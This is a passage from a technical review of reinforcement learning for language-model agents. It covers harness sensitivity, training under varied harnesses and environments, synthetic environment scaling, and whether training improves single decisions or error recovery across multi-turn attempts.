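The agent failed four times out of five after the fields were reversed, even though the reversal removed no information and made no task harder. A language model can be sensitive to layout before any reinforcement learning, so this result alone does not show how much of the sensitivity came from training. A comparison of agents trained under six harnesses gives better evidence that training makes an agent's preferences specific to its harness. In every harness, the agent trained there came closest to the best policy.

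The same theory separates two effects of a new harness. An agent's return (its reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model) equals

$$J = C - M$$

where $C$ is the best return that any policy could achieve with the harness, and $M$ is what this agent loses by acting differently from the best policy. Reversing the fields left $C$ at 0.438 but raised $M$ from 0.015 to 0.484, so the return fell from 0.423 to −0.046. In the form example, both terms change, because losing the automatic test also lowers what the best policy can achieve.

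A better harness can therefore make a trained agent worse at first. Mu and colleagues added an action that performed two clicks at once. This raised the best possible return, but the agent's success fell until it had trained with the new action. It then did better than before, and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training with the old harness. Of nine harness changes that at first lowered the agent's return, the seven that raised $C$ led to a better agent after more training, while the two that lowered $C$ did not.

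Comparing harnesses with a fixed agent can thus lead a developer to reject the better one. The ALFWorld results support this, because the rich harness helped much more when agents trained with it from the start. But the calculations depend on a small environment with a known best policy. For coding agents, Mu and colleagues had to use a stronger model in place of the best policy. Their estimate of $C - M$ ranked five coding harnesses in the same order as a 9-billion-parameter model's success rates, which ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because only five harnesses were compared.

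### Training under many harnesses

An obvious remedy is to vary the interface during training, so that memorising any one version no longer helps. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team, describes doing this for a commercial coding agent. The team had seen agents trained in a single harness make more formatting errors when the rules for calling tools changed, behave worse when the history came in a different order, and fail to plan for themselves when a harness did not tell them when to reflect or stop.

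The team rewrote tool names, argument formats, outputs and prompts in its training data but kept the underlying functions the same. It judged each attempt by running automatic tests on the finished code, so the same task could run under many different harnesses. The team also left some software missing, made some commands fail and cut some outputs short, so that the agent would learn to continue after an error.

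For reinforcement learning, it used both mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that leaves the history uncompressed, and more complex products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, which often shorten or reorganise the history. The harnesses differed in the format of tool calls, the amount of history available and how much planning they did for the agent.

This remedy affects the choice of training algorithm. A harness that summarises its history or passes work to a second agent can split one attempt into several training samples with different beginnings. It is then unclear which samples GRPO should compare. This is partly why the team chose PPO with a critic. The critic receives the final test results during training, much as SWEET-RL's critic receives the reference solution.

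The finished model came second to Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in real code repositories. These scores can't show how much the varied harnesses contributed, because its developers also introduced new training environments, rewards and methods for combining specialised models. The team ran all the main benchmarks in Claude Code, which was one of the training harnesses, so the results also don't measure how well the agent works in an unfamiliar harness.

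Lv and colleagues isolated the effect of varied tool descriptions, but only for models trained by imitation. They replaced 30% of the training examples with versions that reworded the tools' names and descriptions, then measured how much accuracy fell when the tools in the test environment were changed. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but its new description said not to use it. Accuracy fell by 50.4 points after ordinary imitation and by 14.9 after the varied training. The untrained model lost 29.8 points, so the varied training left the model less sensitive to this change than it was before any training. When the order of two tools changed, the varied training reduced the loss from 28.0 to 10.6 points.

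This variation helped much less when a tool's reply contained an instruction to use a different tool, with the loss falling only from 45.3 to 34.2 points. Adding training examples with unexpected replies reduced that loss to 3.2 points, but helped little when the order of tools changed. Agents seem to need variety in the features that will differ later, which is hard to arrange if a developer does not know what those features will be.

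It may also help to choose an interface that is familiar from pretraining. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained 4-billion-parameter agents on tasks too long to fit in their working context, so the agents had to save notes. One agent could keep notes in ordinary files, and another had six special memory tools. Before training, the special tools were less natural to the model than file commands for every purpose tested. Giving the file tool an unfamiliar name made almost no difference, so the tool's name did not explain the gap.

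After reinforcement learning, the agent with files succeeded in 54.4% of tasks across four environments, and the agent with special tools in 25.3%. Most of this gap came from a shopping environment, and in coding the two agents did equally well. The agent with special tools tried its memory tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Luo and colleagues think the tools were too unlike anything in the model's pretraining. With so few attempts, reinforcement learning could teach this agent almost nothing about when to use its memory.

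## The view that the training environments are too few and too simple

Varying the names and formats of tools stops an agent from relying on them, but the agent can still rely on facts that hold only in its training tasks. Relying on these facts earns full reward during training, so neither a better critic nor more precise credit assignment would discourage it. On this view, the remedy is to train in more environments or more demanding ones. Experiments support this fairly well when the test environments resemble the training ones, but less well when they don't.

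### A perfect policy for ten houses

Suppose an agent trains in ten houses. Each house has 20 places where a lettuce could be, but the lettuce in a given house is always in the same place, and the list of furniture shown at the start is enough to tell the houses apart. The agent can recognise the house and go straight to the right place, or it can open the places one by one, which takes 10.5 openings on average. With a plain outcome reward, both policies earn 1 in every house, so training gives the agent no reason to learn to search. If each opening reduces the reward by 0.02, memorising earns 0.98 and searching earns about 0.79, so training favours memorising.

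In an eleventh house, where the lettuce could be in any of the 20 places, the searching agent still always finds it. A memorising agent that goes to one remembered place, and doesn't look elsewhere if the lettuce isn't there, succeeds one time in 20. More training in the same ten houses wouldn't help, because the memorising agent already has the highest possible score there.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, gave this problem a general form. Whatever the agent observed in training, $D$, is compatible with many possible environments $M$, such as different rules about where lettuces lie in a house with this furniture. At test time the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in. Its expected score is therefore an average over all of them:

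$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of $M$ given the training data $D$. The standard model of partial observability is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this case, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in, and it is hidden only because the agent has seen too few examples. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

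They prove that a policy which is optimal for one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily worse at test time than the best available policy. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, peeking is better unless the robot reads at least 95% of new maps correctly. Peeking can therefore be the best choice for a robot that doesn't know which zoo it is in, even though it would never be the best choice if the robot knew.

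In one of their experiments, an agent had to guess what an image showed until it got the answer right. An agent trained with a standard method often kept repeating the same wrong guess, because its first guess had always been right in training. Ruling out each wrong answer after trying it would have worked much better. They also tested a remedy that trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels and penalises each policy for departing from their combination. On four video games with 200 training levels each, the combined policy did better than PPO on new levels in three. When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from.

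These were small networks that learned from images. A language model has learned from pretraining that people keep lettuce in fridges, and its history shows which places it has searched. It may therefore search a new house sensibly even if training never rewarded searching. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a GRPO agent lost less than 3 points in ALFWorld's new rooms, so memorising the training rooms can't have mattered much there. The theory proves that such failures can happen but doesn't show that they are common.

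This view may apply better to unseen environments. An agent that trains only in WebShop learns nothing about how a household simulator responds to a mistake, however many purchases it makes. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks to one environment $E_0$ improves the agent's expected score there, $V(E_0)$, but a general agent needs a high average of $V(E)$ over many environments. The policy that maximises $V(E_0)$ may not maximise that average.

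### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent keeps its other abilities. They ranked their 8-billion-parameter agents in each unseen environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total means the agent kept more of its other abilities. Two properties seemed to match the totals. The first is the amount of information in the state, measured as the average number of characters the agent has to read. The second is planning complexity, measured as the average length of an attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 turns. They took both measurements from 128 attempts per environment by the model after its supervised warm-up.

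| Training environment | Characters per state | Turns per attempt | Sum of ranks, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more of the agents' performance on other tasks than training on the realistic ALFWorld, so realism doesn't seem to be what makes a training environment useful. After twice as much training, the Sokoban agents had improved more on their own task than the ALFWorld and WebShop agents had on theirs, and they still ranked above both on other tasks. Their advantage therefore wasn't simply a result of having learned less in training.

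The difference between the agents trained on Sokoban and ALFWorld is small, though. With the warm-up, the Sokoban agent scored only 3 or 3.5 points higher than the ALFWorld agent in ScienceWorld and WebShop. Without the warm-up, the two agents were level in WebShop.

The two measurements are also less direct than their names suggest. "Planning complexity" here is mostly the model's failure rate, which could be high because a task needs a long plan or for some other reason. Before reinforcement learning, the warmed-up model solved 14.1% of Sokoban tasks. At that rate, failures alone would contribute about 43 of the 44 turns in the table. The same calculation gives about 41 of 43.5 turns in ScienceWorld, 39 of 42 in ALFWorld and 31 of 33.9 in WebShop. The character count depends on how the researchers wrote the state down. Sokoban's count is high partly because of the list of coordinates.

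Above all, the pattern rests on only four environments, and neither property alone puts them in the right order. With so few cases, some other pairs of properties would probably fit just as well. Liu and colleagues describe their evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

### Adding irrelevant text

A stronger test is to change one of the properties without changing the task. Liu and colleagues did this by inserting irrelevant text into the observations in about half of the training attempts, while keeping the goals, actions and rewards the same. In a household task, the text might mention that the wall is blue or describe a monitor showing a shopping page. They suggest increasing the amount of text until success in the training environment starts to drop noticeably.

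Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent after ordinary training, then after training with the added text. Each experiment had three runs.

| Trained in | Warm-up | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | No | – | 15.2 / 23.8 | 14.0 / 11.2 | – |
| WebShop | No | 10.8 / 17.8 | – | 12.8 / 11.0 | – |
| Sokoban | No | 20.5 / 21.2 | 15.0 / 24.8 | – | – |
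| ALFWorld | Yes | – | 30.5 / 30.3 | 9.8 / 11.0 | 10.0 / 12.5 |
| WebShop | Yes | 17.0 / 25.8 | – | 9.0 / 11.8 | 13.8 / 15.5 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 20.0 / 20.8 | 34.0 / 37.0 | – | 13.0 / 13.0 |

Eleven of the 15 scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. Four of the rises were between 7 and 10 points. Without the warm-up, both Sokoban scores fell. The average rise was 3.6 points without the warm-up and 2.3 with it. (For the model without the warm-up, the percentage gains that Liu and colleagues print are larger than these scores imply. After ALFWorld training, for example, they print a gain of 32.6%, but the scores give about 20%.)

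This is a useful result for such an easy change, which hardly affected success in the training environment. But the change reduced the losses without eliminating them. Only one of the 15 scores with added text was higher than before reinforcement learning. After WebShop training with the warm-up, the ALFWorld score rose from 21.9 to 25.8.

It also isn't clear that the amount of information was responsible. The added text made observations longer, but it also made them less predictable, so an agent that had memorised their usual form would do worse in training. That benefit would come from variety, as it does when training under several harnesses. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every observation would increase the length without the variety and show which one matters. The added text also shouldn't come from the test environments, because an ALFWorld agent that repeatedly sees shopping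 pages on a monitor during training is no longer completely new to WebShop's content.

### One environment after another

If one environment teaches too little, a developer can add another. Xi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving and then trained it in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The model usually did about as well in the second environment as a model trained only there, and it mostly kept its performance in the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.50 in TextCraft, compared with 80.88 for a model trained only there, and its WebShop score went from 86.50 to 86.32.

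Environments that had hurt performance when used alone also hurt it as a second stage. Training in TextCraft had raised the WebShop score to 38.30, but further training in BabyAI reduced it to 23.0. Transfer to ALFWorld was as difficult as before, and ALFWorld scores fell for all three agents that trained first in TextCraft and then in another environment. By contrast, every agent that trained first in WebShop and never in TextCraft ended 10 to 16 points above the untrained model in TextCraft.

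The order of training made a large difference in environments the agent had not trained in. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft, and 10.00 points higher in ALFWorld, than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues think the better order worked as a curriculum, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little. The ALFWorld result does not fit the simpler explanation that the last environment has the strongest influence. SearchQA training alone lowered the ALFWorld score by 9.8 points and BabyAI training alone raised it slightly, so ending with SearchQA should have given the lower score. Repeated runs would be valuable, since chance in a single run may account for part of the differences between the two orders.

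Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture. Both methods gave good results overall. The order of sequential training made little difference to the final scores, although agents forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the other environments. These results are encouraging for a developer who can train in every environment that matters, but they don't show transfer to unseen environments, because none were left to test.

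### Reshaping an environment around the agent's weaknesses

A developer can also get more out of an existing environment by adapting its tasks to the agent. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a layer of code around the environment, leaving the original program and its checker unchanged. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the layer might hide the mug in a closed drawer before the attempt begins, cut the description of the room to two sentences, or add a second chore to do afterwards. Hiding the mug stops the agent from relying on a remembered location, which was the shortcut in the ten-house example.

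A program called EnvRigger chooses the first two kinds of change automatically. It analyses the agent's attempts to find a weakness, then writes a change that should expose it. It tests the agent on the changed task, and rejects or revises the change if the task is now impossible or still too easy. If the agent is struggling, EnvRigger can instead make a task easier, for instance by completing its first steps in advance.

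Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the original tasks and another on the reshaped ones, then tested both on a separate set of tasks.

| Trained on | ALFWorld, in distribution | ALFWorld, out of distribution | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 81.4 | 89.6 | 75.6 | 66.0 |
| Reshaped tasks | 87.9 | 88.8 | 79.2 | 67.4 |

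Reshaping helped most on in-distribution ALFWorld tasks and made no real difference on out-of-distribution ones. One reason may be that the agent trained on the original tasks already did better out of distribution than in distribution, so there was no drop in performance to fix. All the tests used the environments where the agents had trained, so they don't measure how well the agents generalise to unseen environments.

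Huang and colleagues obtained their largest reported gain, 9.0 points on ALFWorld's out-of-distribution tasks, without reinforcement learning. They turned attempts on reshaped tasks into short written advice and gave it to a Gemini model whose weights did not change. They used the same method to compare sources of advice on SWE-bench Verified. With 300 environments of each type, advice from reshaped tasks raised success from 47.67% to 54.79%, compared with 52.13% for original tasks and 50.37% for newly generated ones. Choosing tasks to suit the agent helped more there than having more of them, but nobody has shown that the same holds when the weights change.

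### New environments or just more tasks?

More environments usually come with more tasks and more training, so a better result doesn't show which of these helped. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated them in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They varied one kind of data at a time and fitted the results to

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

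where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate, $D$ is the amount of that kind of data, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much of it they added. Doubling $D$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$, so a larger exponent means a faster improvement.

The study distinguishes between a new world, such as another code repository, app or website, and a new structure within the same world, such as different tools or a different way of reporting test results. The last column follows from the exponents.

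| What the developer doubles | Exponent $\alpha$ | Cut in removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The most direct comparison kept the number of environments, the computing power and the amount of training signal fixed. One agent trained on software repairs in a single repository with 64 structural variants, and another trained in eight repositories with eight variants each. In repositories that neither had seen, the first agent succeeded 18.0% of the time and the second 26.1%. Adding tasks to a small set of environments brought almost no improvement.

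This is the best evidence that variety itself helps, but the test tasks were new only to a limited degree. An agent in a new repository still reads code, edits files and runs tests. Moving from ALFWorld to WebShop changes far more, and He and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

Cost can also reverse the ranking. He and colleagues put the cost of generating an environment at $4.10 and a task at $0.18, so a developer who can only create variants of an existing world should usually buy tasks. New worlds are worth more, but a real repository with working tests may cost too much to be a better buy than tasks. Repeated attempts were the worst use of money in every case. With the same amount of compute, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% on mathematics problems with the recommended mixture and 42.9% when nearly all the budget went on more attempts.

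Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern in agents that work from images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, they gathered 200 environments and increased the number used in training while keeping total computing power fixed. Performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. They then compared models trained in a single environment with one model trained on a mixture, using text and image versions of the same environments. The mixture lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images.

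Zhu and colleagues found that updates from different environments pushed the model's weights in opposite directions more often in the image version than in the text version, although the rules were identical. They therefore selected 30 environments that together required all 72 core abilities they had identified, avoiding pairs that were redundant or in conflict. Training on these 30 gave better results than training on all 200. Most research on language-model agents is closer to the text version, where mixing environments reduced performance only slightly. Still, with a fixed amount of training, each added environment leaves less practice for the others, so a larger number can't be better in every case.

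### Thousands of synthetic environments

Few developers could build thousands of environments by hand, so several groups have language models write them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one such process. An agent collects data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. The agent then invents a task, a solution and a program that checks answers, and makes the task harder step by step. The solution may use only the tools and cannot read the database directly. One task whose solution is hard to find but easy to check asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel or restaurant, with a limit on meal spending that depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

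DeepSeek kept 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, all of which its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. The tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded at the first attempt 12% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 62% of the time.

To test transfer, DeepSeek trained a supervised checkpoint with reinforcement learning on these synthetic tasks alone and compared it with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning as an agent had covered only search and code. Only training on the synthetic tasks improved scores on the three outside tool-use benchmarks. The number of tasks probably doesn't explain this, because the final model's training data contained far fewer synthetic tasks than coding tasks (24,667) or search tasks (50,275).

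But the synthetic tasks were also more like the benchmarks. Both involve calling unfamiliar functions to read and change a database, which is a small part of repairing code or searching the web. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the variety of the synthetic environments mattered or only their resemblance to the benchmarks. Training on 4,417 tasks in a handful of such environments would separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance.

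In *Agent-World* (2026), a more recent report, researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built 1,978 environments from web data and real tool descriptions, and varied how many they used in training. As the number rose from zero to the full set, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on four parts of tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came by 500 environments. Web search rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for half of the total improvement. The other three parts rose by about 13 points on average.

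This rise reflects imitation training as well as reinforcement learning. The score at zero environments equals that of the original Qwen3 model, whereas the full method first trains the model to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger one, and the report doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. The improvement was also uneven. Full training raised scores on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks from 34.0% to 72.8% in retail and from 26.5% to 40.0% for airlines, but lowered the score on one set of simpler function-calling questions from 90.2% to 83.3%.

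*Agent-World* also tried choosing new tasks to suit the agent, much as EnvRigger does. It took another group's model, looked for environments where the model did badly and trained it on new tasks of that kind. After two rounds, the model's τ²-Bench score had risen from 37.9% to 41.6%. We can't tell how much of this gain came from targeting the model's weaknesses, because there is no comparison with the same amount of extra training on random tasks.

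Two other studies found smaller gains over narrower ranges. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 environments raised a BFCL score from 35.00% to 37.50% and a τ²-Bench score from 27.33% to 32.37%. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all improved on BFCL's multi-turn tasks as the number of environments went from 50 to 75 to 85. The second gain was smaller, which the paper describes as diminishing returns, but the second step also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

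There may also be a limit to how much real data synthetic data can replace. He et al. kept the total amount of data fixed and replaced more and more of the real data with synthetic data. Success fell 5% below the level with real data alone when there were about 9 synthetic environments, about 3.4 synthetic tasks, or 1.4 synthetic trajectories for every real one. They suggest that synthetic environments can replace the most real data because environments consist of code, and an interpreter exposes many mistakes as soon as the agent acts. A model's own trajectories have no such outside check, so its errors can accumulate.

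### Frontier models

Apart from DeepSeek's, the largest models in these controlled experiments have 14 billion parameters. Evidence about frontier models comes mainly from tests of finished systems. METR, which evaluates such systems, says the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Such progress is some evidence against a complete failure to generalise, provided that the models did not train on METR's test tasks. Work that is hard to score would be a stronger test, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt and so is difficult to apply directly to such work. If agents learned only what their training tasks rewarded, we would expect them to improve quickly on programming problems with automatic tests but little on work without them. Rapid gains on both would suggest that some of what the models learn carries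 over.

Such gains could also come from better pretraining, which could improve both kinds of work without any transfer from reinforcement learning. Or they could come from training on work that has no automatic test, which developers can do by asking another model to grade it. DeepSeek did this for some of its search tasks, using detailed written criteria.

Even if reinforcement learning caused all of the gains, they might not reflect transfer to unseen environments. Suppose a frontier model does well on a data-analysis task that METR wrote from scratch. This is success in an unseen environment only if the model never trained on data analysis. If it trained on hundreds of similar projects, it has succeeded at a new task in a familiar environment, which Xi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model could also do. Outside evaluators cannot distinguish these cases without a list of the training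 tasks, because the score would be the same in both.

Wide coverage is a plausible explanation because developers have good reason to train on the work that METR tests. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and DeepSeek's published training data include more than 30,000 tasks that involve writing code. The distinction between wide coverage and generalisation matters to users only when their work is of a kind that no developer has trained on, which is where the small-model experiments found the weakest transfer.

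## Whether training improves single decisions or whole sequences

An agent may succeed more often after training because it makes better decisions at each turn, or because it manages the whole sequence better, for instance by noticing and correcting a mistake. Knowing which is true would help in choosing between the explanations. If training raises success without improving single decisions, finer credit assignment should help, because the reward isn't reaching the decisions it should improve. If training mainly teaches an agent to combine skills it already had, transfer should depend on which of those skills a new task needs, and finer credit assignment would do little for a task that needs other skills.

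### More attempts and more turns

Zhu and colleagues studied this in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their four main environments were FrozenLake (here without slipping), InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries a database, the function-calling benchmark BFCL, and DeepCoder-MT, where it submits a program, sees the results of the tests and revises it. They used a measure called Pass@(K,T), which comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* It is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ turns. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts succeeded within $T$ turns, the estimate is

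$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all fail. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and $K = 3$, it is 56/120, so Pass@(3,T) is about 53%.

With a generous turn limit, the trained models continued to outperform the untrained ones as $K$ rose to 128. This held for GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, for two models from other families, and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. The result was very different with a tighter turn limit. Each cell below gives Pass@8 (%) for the untrained model, then the GRPO-trained model.

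| Environment | Full limit (turns) | 4B, quarter of limit | 4B, full limit | 8B, quarter of limit | 8B, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 / 28.7 | 61.6 / 72.4 | 34.0 / 31.9 | 58.5 / 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 / 29.2 | 48.3 / 59.0 | 42.8 / 31.5 | 56.8 / 66.5 |
| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 26.4 / 30.2 | 4.8 / 3.8 | 37.8 / 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 / 23.1 | 33.5 / 46.0 | 29.8 / 27.0 | 40.8 / 49.4 |

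When limited to a quarter of the turns, the trained model was never ahead. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a programming task can be solved with a single correct program, so the limit can't explain that result. With the full number of turns, both model sizes gained least on BFCL. The agents tested on BFCL had trained in EnvFactory's environments, whereas the other three sets of test tasks were much closer to their training tasks.

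### Two models in the same situation

To compare single decisions, Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of attempts, half from the untrained 4B model and half from the trained one. In each situation, each model proposed 16 actions. The researchers scored FrozenLake actions by their exact value assuming perfect play for the remaining turns, which a program can calculate because the game is small. They scored DeepCoder-MT actions by the share of unit tests that the proposed program passed.

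The trained model had the higher average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming ones. Some of the rest may be ties, but its overall average was no higher either. It tended to do worse early in an attempt and better later.

The result reversed after a mistake. The researchers injected random moves that took the FrozenLake agent further from its goal, and used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to damage programs so that they passed fewer tests. From these positions, the trained model chose better in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. When both models continued from the same errors, the trained one eventually succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the untrained one. In programming, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%. A test on BFCL used real errors instead of artificial ones. After 191 failed tool calls from recorded attempts,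 the trained model's next action fixed the error 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

It would be too strong to conclude that training improves sequences and not decisions. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ be the advantage of a turn when the untrained model takes all the turns after it. As in the derivation of SWEET-RL's critic, the advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to the reward minus the starting value. Averaging over the trained agent's attempts gives

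$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t A_{\text{old}}(h_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. If the reward has risen, the trained agent's turns must be better on balance, by this standard and in the situations that it reaches. The measurements above use other standards and a different mix of situations. In DeepCoder-MT, for example, a rough first program scores badly even if its test results lead straight to the right answer. So the improvement does lie in single decisions, but mostly in those that follow a mistake or come late in an attempt.

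During DeepCoder-MT training, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the quality of single programs, measured on a fixed set of 512 situations, fell by 0.097. Early decisions may have become more careless because an agent with ten tries loses nothing by getting the first one wrong.

### How small differences multiply

If each turn goes right with probability $p$ and any error ruins the attempt, an attempt of $t$ turns succeeds with probability $p^t$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why small gains in reliability matter so much on long tasks. Raising $p$ from 95% to 97% lifts success from 77% to 86% over 5 turns, but from 21% to 40% over 30 turns.

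The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself. Suppose instead that a task needs 20 correct turns, and that an agent can repair an error if it has turns to spare. The untrained agent makes an error on 10% of turns and repairs 40% of its errors, so it stays on track with probability $1 - 0.10 \times 0.6 = 0.94$ per turn. The trained agent makes an error on 11% of turns but repairs 60% of its errors, which gives $1 - 0.11 \times 0.4 = 0.956$. Over 20 turns, the untrained agent succeeds 29% of the time and the trained agent 41%. With no spare turns, any error fails the task, and the success rates are 12% and 10%. An agent that is better only at repairs would therefore produce the pattern in the table, including the reversal.

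Language models often lack the ability to recover from errors to begin with. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of numbers to add up over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. Models made more errors at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong totals, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. An agent that trains on its own attempts practises continuing from flawed histories, which may be how it learns to recover, though neither group tested this.

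Zhu and colleagues also looked for the multiplication in the models' probabilities by calculating the negative log-probability that the untrained model gives to each action on Terminal-Bench. It averaged 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions and 12.20 for the trained model's, and the two distributions overlapped a lot. The gap of 1.95 means that the untrained model gives a typical action of the trained model about one-seventh the probability it gives its own, which is a small difference for one turn. If every turn had the same gap, a 20-turn sequence would be about $10^{17}$ times less likely.

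They then scored whole attempts by summing the difference in log-probability between the trained and untrained models, as DPO does with its reference model. The sum was about 228 for the trained model's successes and 26 for the untrained model's. A difference of 186 remained when they compared attempts of similar length. They infer that training makes individually plausible actions combine reliably into long sequences. This is weaker evidence than the error tests. On average, a model gives its own output a higher probability than another model does, so the sum would grow with length for almost any two different models. The sum also includes the written reasoning, which the single-action measure leaves out.

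### What the untrained model could already reach

The lead at large $K$ is surprising because research on single responses had found the opposite. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers checked the 25 hardest GSM8K problems the untrained model had solved and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

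Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model find solutions faster but did not enable it to solve problems it could not solve before. They suggested that interaction over several turns might overcome this limit.

Much of the contrast may arise because per-step gains compound over a long task, even if the model learns no new skill. Suppose training raises the chance of getting a step right from 70% to 85%. On a one-step problem, both models almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, so the trained model's advantage disappears. On a 20-step task where every step must be right, a single attempt succeeds 0.08% of the time before training and 3.9% after. Within 128 attempts, the untrained model has a 10% chance of at least one success and the trained model a 99% chance. This can make it appear that only a trained model can solve the task, although a few thousand attempts would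 be enough for the untrained model too.

Zhai and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. The untrained model solved 77 within 64 attempts and the GRPO-trained model solved 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. It was also slightly worse with a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, which is surprising because GRPO rewards single-attempt success. The difference between GRPO and imitation is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. For each question, the imitation model tried about 15 different search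 sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for the GRPO model.

Later work on single responses has mostly confirmed the finding but made it less absolute. Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. Problems that only one model in a pair could solve within eight tries added at most 2.1 points to the trained models' scores. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training brings some previously unsolved problems within reach, but that the model loses the ability to solve a larger number of others as training continues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts when a teacher gives targeted help on problems near the model's limit, though a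 teacher also supplies outside knowledge.

Single decisions matter within a response. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained 4-billion-parameter model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Each substitution also affected everything the model wrote afterwards, so a few local choices were enough to redirect a whole solution.

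### Signals for each turn, and a varying turn limit

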